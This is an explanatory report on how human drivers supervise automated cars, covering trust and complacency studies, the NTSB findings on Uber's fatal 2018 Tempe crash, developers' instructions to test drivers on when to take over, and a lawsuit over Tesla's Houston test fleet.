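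Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) analysed the same 76 drives in more detail in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. A safety driver in the back seat stood in for the automation, a common way to imitate a system better than any on sale. The car travelled at up to 70 km/h. The object first came into view about 11 seconds before the car would reach it, disappeared behind the lead vehicle, and reappeared with about three seconds left. Researchers had told every participant that objects in the lane might require them to intervene, and 60 of the 76 had received detailed classroom training.

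Crash rates were similar whether or not researchers required participants to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of the 30 participants with this rule crashed (30%), as did 12 of the 46 without it (26%). The rule also did not lead people to steer any earlier.

Trust made much more difference. After the drive, participants rated how far they had trusted the automation to handle the object. Of the 46 drivers who reported high trust, 21 crashed, compared with none of the 26 who reported low trust. The timings suggest that the high-trust drivers noticed the object as early as the others but waited for the car to deal with it. Both groups first looked surprised about 7.5 seconds before reaching the object. But the typical low-trust driver began steering 1.91 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.10 seconds for the typical high-trust driver, a difference of about 16 metres at 70 km/h.

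Pipkorn and colleagues explain the wait by what drivers expect to happen. As a car approaches an obstacle, the obstacle expands in the driver's view. A driver in manual control brakes or steers when it grows faster than expected. A driver who expects the automation to brake will accept more of this expansion before concluding that something is wrong. In interviews after the experiment, 95% of the drivers who crashed had expected the automation to act, and about half of them never steered.

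Inattention also played a part. Pipkorn and colleagues summarise an earlier analysis of the same drives, in which 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour. They were looking at the road when they needed to act, but may not have been following how the car was closing on the vehicle ahead.

Drivers rated their trust after the crash or near miss, and those who had just hit the balloon car may have remembered trusting the system more than they had, so Pipkorn and colleagues treat the link as an association. Participants also knew they were on a test track. Still, the result doesn't depend on the software of the time, because a hidden human did the driving. Current cars may well brake for a stationary vehicle that Volvo's 2016 model would have missed, but the result concerns what happens when a system meets a hazard it can't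 handle after half an hour of handling everything else.

It also complicates the idea of calibrated trust, because a supervisor needs to know where the car fails as well as how often. The evidence from those 30 minutes justified high trust in the car overall, but not trust in its ability to avoid an object in the lane.

### What changes over several drives

Half an hour is too short to show how habits form. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 45 people complete five simulated commutes of 25 minutes, with a day or two between them. A camera system warned them if they looked away from the road for more than five seconds at a time, or for ten seconds in any 30. The car handled everything for 22 drivers, while for the other 23 it reached a limit five times in every drive and asked them to take over with four seconds'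 notice.

Near the end of the fifth drive, the car failed without alerting the driver in either group. It did not slow down for a 10 km/h sign and continued towards a construction barricade 50 metres past the sign. At 30 km/h, this gave the driver 5.79 seconds between the sign and the barricade.

| Outcome of the silent failure | No earlier takeover requests | Five requests in every drive |
|---|---|---|
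| Drivers | 22 | 23 |
| Intervened only after the sign, or not at all | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

Drivers who had dealt with takeover requests reacted sooner, a statistically significant difference. Nkusi and colleagues conclude that seeing a system's limits keeps people from trusting it too much and helps them stay ready. Three decades earlier, Parasuraman and colleagues had similarly found that people monitor automation better when its reliability varies.

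However, Nkusi and colleagues recruited the two groups months apart instead of assigning people at random. The group with takeover requests trusted the car less before the first drive and included more people who drove every day, so some of the difference in reactions could have existed from the start. The sample was mostly young men, and three collisions are too few to compare.

The camera system's limited effect is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on comparing the groups. Both groups looked away from the road about 20% of the time, with no significant change from drive to drive, so a simple measure of attention would not have revealed a problem. Yet more than a third of the drivers who had never met a limit came dangerously close to the barricade. That group's individual glances away also seemed to get longer over the drives, although Nkusi and colleagues didn't test this statistically.

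Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) found a clearer change over time in a field trial, *Rinse and repeat*. They lent Volvos with a driver assistance system to 29 people around Boston for four weeks and filmed them on highways. In two groups of ten, drivers using the system were more likely to handle a phone or other object, or take both hands off the wheel, in the second two weeks than in the first. The remaining nine did so often from the start.

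Researchers had emphasised the system's benefits when they trained those nine, and its limitations when they trained the other groups. The training may not explain the difference, because the software had also changed between groups and some people use their phones more than others. The cars dated from 2017, and newer ones monitor drivers more strictly, though IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* suggests that people adapt to that too. The trial still shows that drivers can develop a habit of looking away within a month on familiar roads, with no researcher in the car.

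### Does "complacency" blame the driver for a badly designed job?

Some critics object to the term "complacency" itself. In *Death By Uber 4*, a critique of the official investigation into the Tempe crash, Marc Green argues that the term explains nothing, because investigators infer the driver's complacency from the crash and then use it to explain the crash. According to Green, the test driver, whose glances away from the road became the focus of the case, had already completed 72 uneventful circuits of the same route. The investigators' definition of complacency refers to an "unjustified assumption" that the system is working properly, and Green asks how many more circuits would have justified that assumption. He argues that the uneventful circuits explain the loss of vigilance, and that attributing it to complacency only shifts the blame from the company that designed the job to the driver.

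This is a good objection to blaming a crash on complacency after the fact, but it is less effective against the research, which defines complacency as reduced checking. Cameras can record how often a person checks the road before anything goes wrong, and the glance data from the Volvo experiment distinguished many of the people who later crashed. The explanation isn't circular, because it makes predictions that could turn out to be false.

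Green's argument is stronger on who can change the conditions. The employer decides how long a shift lasts, whether the driver has messages to answer, and whether a second person is in the car. If anything, the finding that people monitor well when they have nothing else to do is a reason to criticize employers who add tasks. If checking less often is partly a sensible response to rare failures, as the formula for T implies, telling drivers off for it is unlikely to work for long.

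Green goes too far in claiming that no one could do better in the same circumstances, because 55 of 76 drivers avoided the object under nearly identical conditions on the Volvo track. People differ, so selecting supervisors could help, for instance by observing how candidates watch the road during a long, quiet drive. But the least trusting people might take over constantly in ordinary traffic. The experiment couldn't measure this, because its only event required a takeover.

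Letting drivers experience the system's limits looks more promising than explaining those limits to them. Explanations, even in classroom sessions, did not prevent the crashes on the test track, whereas drivers who had already handled takeover requests reacted more quickly. The AAA Foundation (2026) found that private drivers in focus groups had learned about their driver assistance systems mainly by trial and error. Its study suggests that interactive lessons in the car may get more people to engage with formal instruction, but it does not show that they watch the road more closely afterwards. Learning by trial and error is also slow on public roads, since a driver whose car fails once in 10,000 miles may wait months for a failure and then have only a few seconds to react.

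In *The ironies of human factors* (2025), Hollnagel and Dekker caution against trying to train all the variation out of people. They argue that safety measures depend on human variability, which the field too often treats as a defect to control. For example, a test driver may brake because something about a junction looks wrong, before being able to say what, and a developer would want to keep that kind of variation.

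## What did Uber's fatal crash in Tempe show about managing supervisors?

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had spent about five of the six seconds before the crash looking down. Uber had chosen the route, decided how many people sat in the car and installed a camera facing the driver, so the case shows how an employer's decisions affect whether a supervisor is ready to take over.

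The main account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. A companion document, *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, covers Uber's staffing, training and rules.

### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg. The table combines its logs with the video of Vasquez.

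| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and suppressed braking | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
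| 0.2 | Ended the suppression, sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged | Began steering left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It treated any object classified as "other" as stationary, and generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would stay in its lane. Each time the classification changed, the system ignored her earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving towards the car's path.

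The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. That estimate is cautious, because two seconds before impact the car was still about 120 feet away and could have stopped in about 70 feet at the braking rate police measured for that road. According to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), police similarly calculated that a driver watching the road could have stopped more than 42 feet short of Herzberg.

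Both estimates assume that an attentive driver would brake soon after seeing the pedestrian. If Vasquez had been watching the road, she would have had time to prevent the crash, but she might still have waited for the car to react, as many drivers did on Volvo's test track.

### Why the car left emergencies to the driver

Uber's system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then held off braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second, the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the driver could take over. If the hazard remained and braking within those limits could still prevent a collision, the car braked. If braking within those limits could not prevent a collision, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car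 gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

According to the NTSB's timeline, the car did not alert the driver until a second after the suppression began, 0.2 seconds before impact. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* instead places the alert at the start of the suppression.

Uber told investigators that it introduced the delay because of false alarms, which could make the car brake violently for a hazard that did not exist. Sudden braking can itself cause crashes. Other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test cars in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, though the NTSB does not attribute those collisions to false alarms. In effect, Uber gave its software a high threshold for emergency braking and relied on the driver to have a lower one. A driver who looked away therefore lost much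 of the protection the software could have provided.

Removing the one-second delay alone would not have helped Herzberg much. Uber limited how quickly braking could increase, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking, but it recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. A rough calculation from these limits suggests that braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35 mph. An alert at that moment would probably have come too late. Vasquez had taken three seconds to assume control about 19 minutes earlier, when the system alerted her that it was disengaging.

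The car, a Volvo, had its own collision warning and automatic braking, which might have worked as another safeguard. Uber had arranged for both to switch off whenever its system was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its automatic braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo was assessing its own product. But when the British organisation Thatcham Research staged the crash on a closed course with a dummy and a bicycle, a standard version of the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

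### Two instructions about when to step in

The NTSB's crash report and its operations report describe the driver's job differently. According to a footnote in the crash report, Uber expected drivers to intervene in an emergency "only if circumstances were truly collision-imminent", not because the system had made an error or misclassified an object. According to the operations report, drivers had to be ready to take control "for any reason", such as the car running a red light, moving into another lane, leaving the intended route or making "any unsafe maneuver".

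These instructions could lead to different decisions. Suppose the car is 200 feet from a person in the road and has not begun to slow. A driver following the broader instruction would brake, while one following the narrower instruction might wait because the car could still respond. The driver couldn't check whether the system had classified the person correctly, since the dashboard tablet showed only the route and the car's progress along it. A driver who waited until a collision was clearly imminent would have much less chance of preventing it.

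The documents may not conflict. The footnote belongs to a passage about emergencies that triggered action suppression, while the operations report describes the job in general. The tablet's buttons also suggest that Uber expected drivers to take over in less serious situations, not only when a collision was imminent. After each takeover, the tablet displayed two buttons for ten seconds. "Critical" was for potentially hazardous situations, and "Autonomy" was for other cases, usually ones where the system had behaved oddly.

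The footnote does not cite a training document, so it is unclear whether drivers ever heard the narrower version. Popular Science's *The role of humans in self-driving cars is even more complicated*, published after the crash, called the circumstances in which Uber expected a takeover "somewhat unclear".

An employer can have good reasons to discourage hasty takeovers. In one of the earlier crashes, an Uber driver took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and steered into a parked car. But a driver can only wait for the right moment if they have seen the hazard. Vasquez had not, so the instructions can't explain why she acted so late.

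### A quiet job with little checking

Vasquez had completed the 11.2-mile test loop 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. On the night of the crash, the system alerted her to take over only once in 39 minutes. Her regular shift ran from 4 p.m. to 2:30 a.m., Friday to Monday, with one 30-minute break and two 10-minute breaks. People tend to check less often under these conditions, for the reasons given in the research on vigilance.

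When Vasquez joined in the summer of 2017, each car carried two people. One sat at the wheel, ready to take over, while the other recorded anything unusual on a laptop. That autumn, Uber combined the jobs and gave the driver a tablet for recording events. Vasquez began working alone on October 25. Uber told the NTSB that the change let it run more cars, and that the tablet had made recording simple enough for one person. Some employees Wired interviewed had heard that the change was meant to spread labour costs over more miles, but Uber denies that cost was a factor.

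The NTSB concluded that the tablet made recording easier but that the driver, now alone, still had more to do than before, including looking away from the road to use it. The change also removed a second person who could watch the road and whose presence reminded the driver to concentrate. Jonathan Barentine, who trained Uber's drivers, told Wired that companies would normally leave a driver alone only with more mature software. Two drivers whom Uber fired for taking photos said they would not have done so with a colleague in the car. They had an interest in blaming the policy, but one of them had broken the rule on his first day alone.

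The video shows how much Vasquez looked away from the road. The car spent 39 minutes on public roads and was moving for 31.5 of them. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for nearly 11 of those 31.5 minutes, or 34%. Her longest glance down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the car hit Herzberg on the next lap. At 45 mph, a car travels about a third of a mile in that time. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds.

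Vasquez told investigators she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but it had recorded no interaction. Records from a streaming service showed her phone had been playing a television show throughout the trip. The long, uneventful route may explain why her attention drifted, but she deliberately started the show, which Uber prohibited.

Uber could check whether drivers were doing this, because every car had a camera facing the driver and managers could review the video afterwards. But Uber told the NTSB that spot checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. It recorded only the checks that found a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the checks identified 18 drivers who had broken the phone rule. Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had watched Vasquez's video before the crash. One supervisor told Wired that the company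 did not watch drivers live because it didn't want them to feel spied on.

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives to warn that some of the car drivers seemed poorly trained. According to Wired, Miller urged the company to put a second person back in each car and to cut the fleet sharply.

### What Uber rewarded and punished

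Vasquez was paid by the hour and could earn a bonus. The NTSB's operations report lists the bonus criteria as professionalism, collaboration, and initiative or ownership. She received the bonus for the last quarter of 2017, when she began driving alone. Uber rewarded her overall performance but, as far as investigators could establish, had not reviewed any video of how she watched the road.

None of the criteria was based on the number of takeovers. A manager might have seen frequent takeovers as a lack of professionalism or as a sign of initiative, but the documents contain no example of either.

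The disciplinary rules didn't penalise takeovers either. They had three levels:

- Negligence meant avoidable mistakes, such as hitting a curb, and led to retraining.
- Serious infractions, such as speeding or running a red light, could lead to dismissal if the driver committed another within 90 days.
- Critical infractions included using drugs, driving recklessly and handling a phone while operating a test car, and the penalty was dismissal.

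A driver who hit a curb during a clumsy takeover might have faced retraining, which gave drivers a small reason to hesitate before taking over. But the same rules gave them a reason to intervene if the car was about to run a red light.

Uber did not apply its harshest penalty consistently. It fired nine of the 18 drivers it caught breaking the phone rule and retrained the other nine. Even a severe penalty also does little to deter drivers who don't expect anyone to look at the video. More frequent checks could have made the penalty a stronger deterrent without making it harsher.

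Pressure to accumulate miles is better documented than any penalty for intervening. Former employees told Wired that leaders wanted them to "crush miles", and by late 2017 Uber claimed to be driving 84,000 autonomous miles a week. This pressure probably affected staffing more than individual takeovers. A driver who takes control for ten seconds loses only a few hundred feet of autonomous driving, but a company can run twice as many cars with the same staff by putting one person in each car instead of two. Leaked figures show that Uber also tracked miles per intervention, which would give managers a more direct reason to dislike takeovers, but this measure wasn't among the bonus criteria.

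The documents therefore provide much stronger evidence that Uber failed to check whether drivers were watching than that it paid them to leave the system on. Managers could still have discouraged takeovers informally, which wouldn't appear in a list of bonus criteria.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all public-road testing the day after the crash and resumed on December 20, 2018, on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters. By then it had changed both the job and the car, as the NTSB's crash report describes:

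| | At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two, with the passenger recording events |
| Checks on attention | Occasional review of video | Live camera that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor |
| Time at the wheel | Up to 10 hours, with a break after at most 4.5 | Up to 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2 |
| Maximum test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |
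| Braking in an emergency | Suppressed for one second, and never just to soften an impact | Immediate, even if a collision is unavoidable |
| Volvo's warning and automatic braking | Off in autonomous mode | On |

Uber also quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could increase, and changed the software to account for people crossing outside crosswalks and to keep a record of an object's earlier positions. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg.

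After the crash, Uber required drivers to sign a separate phone policy and let any employee ask for testing to stop over a safety concern. A new safety department, independent of the development and testing teams, took over operational safety and training. Uber's internal audit had recommended revising the company's measures of driver performance to reward safety and attentiveness. The NTSB's operations report doesn't identify the new measures or indicate whether they included takeovers.

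The live camera was probably the most important change to supervision because it could correct a driver within seconds, whereas the old system relied on someone reviewing the video later. It would have been well suited to catching Vasquez's glances away from the road, many of which lasted several seconds. It would be less useful for a driver who watches the road but expects the car to brake.

The NTSB wrote that these changes "begin to address" the failures it had found, but there is little evidence of how well each one worked, because Uber introduced them together and on a much easier route. At 25 mph, a car stops in about a third of the distance it needs at 44 mph, so a late takeover is less dangerous. Uber reported no increase in unnecessary hard braking after removing the suppression, but it had not tested this at the speed of the Tempe crash.

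### Who took the blame

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. This finding does not assign legal fault. The agency listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The state's committee on self-driving vehicles had met only twice, according to IEEE Spectrum.

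Green, who objects to the term "complacency", also argues on the website Visual Expert that this conclusion contradicts the NTSB's own analysis, which emphasises how badly people supervise automation. The two do conflict somewhat, because the NTSB calls Vasquez's prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and an employer should plan for typical effects. But a driver who watches television is still responsible for doing so, even if the company created conditions that made distraction likely. A stronger criticism is that the report gives no method for deciding which of these failures was the probable cause and which were only contributing factors.

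Prosecutors distinguished more sharply between Vasquez and Uber. A year after the crash, an Arizona prosecutor announced that the state would not charge Uber. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on September 15, 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article. A conviction would have carried at least a year in prison (KTNV, *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*). On July 28, 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment instead. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, 2023). The offence can become a misdemeanour if she completes her probation.

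Because the case ended in a plea, no jury decided how much responsibility a test driver bears when the system also fails. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* questions whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. That doubt is fair for a driver who gets an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, but a driver who had been watching the road would have had several seconds to respond.

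Elish (2019) makes the best-known argument that people like Vasquez take too much of the blame, in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A moral crumple zone is an operator who absorbs the blame for a system's failure, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the occupants. Elish argues that the operator protects the technology's reputation.

Elish develops the idea from two older accidents. In the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps supplying cooling water, and early news coverage focused on human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, and managers had ignored recurring problems with the filters. In the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot returned control to the pilots, who responded wrongly. News reports emphasised the pilots'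 confusion more than the known fault in the sensors or how automation had reduced their flying practice.

The aftermath in Tempe resembled these cases in some ways. Within days, the police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault but did not rule out charges against Vasquez. After police released the streaming records, coverage focused more on her. Wired reports that a technical program manager phoned the detective leading the investigation, worried that Vasquez would take too much of the blame and that Uber's haste to expand the fleet would be overlooked.

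The strongest objection is that Vasquez had more control than the pilots or the plant operators, who were trying to solve a confusing problem with poor information. She had a clear view of the road, a brake pedal and a rule against using her phone, and she didn't need to diagnose anything to stop the car. Some of her fellow test drivers also blamed her. One of the drivers fired for taking a photo told Wired that what she did was far worse than his lapse.

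Elish allows for this objection. She accepts that moral crumple zones don't occur in every automated system, and that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable because machines can't be. But she complains that "human error" usually refers to the operator and rarely to the designers or managers. In Tempe, Vasquez had no control over the managers' decisions to remove the second person, leave the video largely unwatched and accept a design that depended on continuous attention.

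Uber faced some consequences too. Arizona suspended its testing, the company closed its Tempe operation and laid off the staff, and it settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within ten days. The idea of a moral crumple zone fits the criminal case better than it fits the NTSB's investigation, which criticised Uber at length.

The prosecution gives other test drivers a strong personal reason to watch the road. It gives their employers much less reason to pay for a second person or for someone to review the video, since the state charged only the driver.

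## What have developers told paid test drivers about when to take over?

Uber's documents described two duties, a broad one to take over for any unsafe manoeuvre and a narrow one to act only when a collision was imminent. Some test drivers on Project Rodeo, a Tesla team that tests Full Self-Driving software on public roads, say they received the narrow instruction explicitly. Business Insider described the team in October 2024 after interviewing nine test drivers and three engineers.

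### Tesla's Project Rodeo

Tesla trained the team to push its driver assistance software to its limits, according to The Drive's article about the investigation, *Being a Tesla Self-Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job Ever*. One group, the "critical intervention" drivers, said they were trained to take over only to prevent a crash. Under such a rule, a driver lets the car stray from its lane or miss a signal as long as it isn't about to hit anything. The engineers wanted to see how a mistake developed, which they couldn't do if the driver took over early. Some drivers feared losing their jobs if they took over sooner.

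Test drivers outside this group said they could take over whenever they felt uncomfortable, but some later received feedback that they had disengaged too early.

The drivers described several near misses. In one, the car lunged at a cyclist, who jumped off his bike as the driver braked. The driver said the trainer was pleased with the timing. None of the people interviewed had crashed while testing, and Tesla did not answer Business Insider's detailed questions.

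A driver can learn more from praise like that than from a written rule, and the lesson is dangerous. The driver learns that braking at that moment was soon enough, which was true only for that cyclist, at that speed and on that road surface.

An instruction to prevent crashes at the last moment also leaves very little time to decide. If a car is travelling at 30 mph towards stationary traffic, it must start braking about 97 feet away to stop at an ordinary rate of about 10 feet per second squared. A driver who brakes more than twice as hard can stop in about 43 feet, but the car covers another 37 feet or so during a reaction time of 0.83 seconds, the average for Google's and Mercedes-Benz's test drivers in California's early reports. The driver must therefore start reacting about 80 feet from the traffic. That is 17 feet, or 0.4 seconds, after the car should have started braking, and in that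 time the driver has to notice that it isn't braking and decide to take over. A driver who takes 1.2 seconds to react has no time to wait.

Waiting is sometimes right, as in the earlier stop sign example, where the driver waits only as long as the extra information is worth the added risk of a crash. A critical intervention driver also waits so that engineers can see more of the failure.

Fear of dismissal can have a large effect on when drivers take over, even if dismissals are rare. The invented driver from earlier who counts a twentieth of the loss from a crash has a takeover threshold of 0.000625. If each early takeover brought a one-in-1,000 chance of losing a job worth 50,000 to that driver, the expected cost would be 50, and the threshold would triple. Nobody has measured how likely Tesla's drivers thought dismissal was, but even a small perceived chance could have affected their decisions.

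These accounts are anonymous, and dissatisfied employees may be more willing than contented ones to talk to a journalist. They are still good evidence that some Tesla drivers worked under this pressure, because several people described it and engineers gave a reason for it. Twelve interviews can't show how many drivers received the instruction or how many crashes, if any, it caused.

It also isn't very reassuring that none of the nine interviewees had crashed. They weren't chosen at random, and even if they had been, there would be about a one in 13 chance of picking nine drivers who hadn't crashed from a team where a quarter had.

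### Instructions at other developers

Former Waymo staff told Business Insider that Waymo ran similar tests only on closed tracks. Former staff of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, said the company told drivers to intervene as soon as the software went off course.

On a closed track, engineers can let a failure continue to see what happens, without endangering a real cyclist. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026) describes using closed courses this way, to test dangerous or rare scenarios "without risk to the general public". Motional also trains its test drivers there, so they can practise taking over before they do it in traffic.

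Tracks can't fully replace public roads, because engineers can only stage situations they have thought of. Motional lists unanticipated scenarios among its reasons for testing on public roads. The best argument for a programme like Rodeo is that some failures will appear only in real traffic. That justifies testing in traffic, but it doesn't mean the driver should wait until the last moment to take over. Once a car has made an unexpected mistake in traffic, engineers can recreate the situation on a track and let the car continue there.

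Some developers have published descriptions of the test driver's job. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, did so in its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2022), and Let's Talk Self-Driving, a public education website, describes the drivers Waymo trains. The table compares the instructions in these sources with those people described to Business Insider.

| Developer | Source of the description | When the driver should take over |
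|---|---|---|
| Tesla, critical intervention drivers | Drivers' accounts | Only to prevent a crash |
| Tesla, other test drivers | Drivers' accounts | When uncomfortable, though some later heard that they had acted too early |
| Cruise | Former staff | As soon as the software goes off course |
| Aurora | Company safety document | In a known condition that the system can't handle |
| Motional | Company safety document | "When required in accordance with operational procedures" |
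| Waymo | Public education website | "If needed" |

The wording for Motional and Waymo would fit almost any threshold for taking over. A Cruise driver who brakes at the first odd movement and a Tesla driver who waits for the cyclist to jump could both say they took over when needed. Drivers presumably get more detailed instructions in training than those made public. But if the training is equally vague, the threshold depends on whoever reviews the takeovers, as Tesla's other test drivers found when they got feedback for using the freedom they had.

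Waymo's policy appears to be fairly cautious, judging by the precautionary takeover in Mountain View that the company analysed on its blog. Only a small share of its Phoenix disengagements prevented a simulated contact, which also suggests caution, although many of the disengagements were routine. Waymo calls its test drivers "autonomous specialists", and its framework for managing their fatigue describes them as highly trained to focus on overseeing the system.

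Caution was common at other companies too. Khan and colleagues noted in their study for the US Department of Transportation that drivers were told to disengage if in any doubt, which is almost the opposite of the critical intervention rule. So Rodeo doesn't represent the whole industry, though the reports don't show how managers reacted to each takeover. All the companies in the table are American, and developers in Britain or China may give their drivers quite different instructions.

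Aurora has the most specific written rule. The company trains its drivers on the conditions the system can handle, such as road types and weather, and tells them to take manual control when they meet a known condition outside those limits. Drivers therefore don't have to estimate the chance of a crash. A driver who sees ice ahead and knows the system isn't designed for it can take over before the truck makes a mistake.

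The rule can't help with a failure that nobody knows about, such as software that doesn't recognise a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. For those cases Aurora relies on the general duty of the "pilot", who sits at the wheel, to keep the vehicle and everyone around it safe at all times. A pilot could hardly meet that duty by waiting until a crash was about to happen.

Aurora also described a "co-pilot", who has a laptop showing how the system perceives nearby vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights, and who tells the pilot about anything that looks wrong. This gives the pilot some of the information that other drivers can get only by waiting to see what the vehicle does. If a pedestrian is missing from the display, for example, the co-pilot can warn the pilot before the truck reaches the point where it ought to brake. In Tempe, Vasquez had neither a co-pilot nor such a display.

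A spoken warning takes time, and a co-pilot can't watch the road while looking at a laptop. The second salary is also expensive, which may tempt a company to combine the jobs, as Uber did. Still, Aurora's arrangement addresses the driver's uncertainty more directly than a rule about how long to wait.

Companies that learn less from each mile on the road also have less reason to want late takeovers. Aurora's software performed more than two million unprotected left turns in simulation before attempting one on a real road. Aurora's chief executive, Urmson (2020), wrote in *Aurora's 2019 California DMV Disengagement Report* that the company used its road miles to collect targeted data in increasingly complex places, and that its nearly unchanged disengagement rate was "by design". A typical mile in 2019 had about three times as many vehicles as the year before, and nearly ten times as many pedestrians.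 If managers expect the rate to stay level as the roads get harder, frequent takeovers don't disrupt their plan. However, Urmson was defending a company that had driven relatively few miles, and the letter doesn't describe how managers responded to individual drivers.

Guidance for the industry is much more detailed on how to choose and watch test drivers than on when they should act. Uber (2025) has published safety guidelines for developers whose cars operate on its platform. The section on vehicle operators suggests rules on where drivers keep their hands and feet, a ban on hand-held devices, regular breaks, and monitoring that alerts an inattentive driver in real time. It also suggests ways to ensure that the driver can regain control at any moment, but not how developers should instruct drivers on when to take over. These measures address drivers like Vasquez, who wasn't looking, but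 a Tesla driver who watches the cyclist closely and waits would satisfy all of them.

Aurora and Motional encourage employees to report safety concerns without fear of retaliation. At Aurora, anyone in the company can ask for road testing to stop, and Motional has a "Red Button" procedure for reporting an immediate or elevated risk. These channels could help a driver who thinks the software is too dangerous to test, or that a trainer is asking drivers to wait too long before taking over. They are less useful for routine decisions about whether to take over, when the driver needs to know that a manager won't hold an unneeded takeover against them.

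### The lawsuit over Tesla's Houston fleet

Javier Medrano, a former Tesla manager, has sued the company in federal court, alleging that it had far too few managers to oversee the drivers in its Houston test fleet. He filed the complaint himself, and his claims remain unproven. Electrek's *Tesla self-driving manager describes scary conditions in robotaxi testing* gives the most detailed account.

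According to the complaint, Medrano became the only operational manager of a fleet that ran around the clock in three shifts and grew from 15 vehicles and drivers to 38. Engadget's *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'* reports that Medrano attributes Tesla's baseline of one manager for 15 drivers to the director of Autopilot, the company's older driver assistance system. Other cities had several safety leads. The drivers allegedly worked an average of 60 to 80 hours a week and were on call at weekends.

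Medrano's duties included auditing video of the driving, weekly ride-alongs and investigating incidents. If the 38 drivers worked the alleged hours, they would drive a combined total of roughly 2,300 to 3,000 hours a week. Watching 1% of that would take 23 to 30 hours a week. If Medrano rode with one driver a week, each driver would get a ride-along about once every nine months, compared with every three and a half months in a group of 15.

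A fleet like this would have few chances to find out that a driver was taking over too late, unless the delay caused a crash. Uber had a similar problem in Tempe, where managers rarely watched the video of their drivers. A driver in the seventieth hour of a work week is also probably slower to notice that the car isn't braking.

The complaint centres on a collision at 2:05 a.m. on March 30, 2025, when one of the test cars allegedly hit a member of the public. Medrano took the emergency call but claims he was so short of sleep that he handled it "while physically asleep" and gave the driver unsafe advice. He later had no memory of the call. The driver stayed at the scene for about an hour, and Engadget reports that an allegedly impaired person approached her there.

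Medrano says he asked for help before the crash. He raised staffing concerns in February 2025 and allegedly received an ultimatum about his performance. When he told the Autopilot director that the workload could stop him sleeping and eating properly, the director allegedly replied, "I don't get the impression you're drowning." He also says a human resources representative told him to put his phone on "Do Not Disturb". Tesla fired him on May 1, 2025, and the director blamed him for not delegating. Tesla then gave his job to a subordinate and brought in two more team leads from Dallas, according to the complaint. Medrano wants his job back, with back pay and damages.

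Tesla did not respond to Electrek's request for comment. The Next Web's *Tesla whistleblower describes dangerous understaffing while testing Full Self-Driving in Houston* also reported no public comment from the company.

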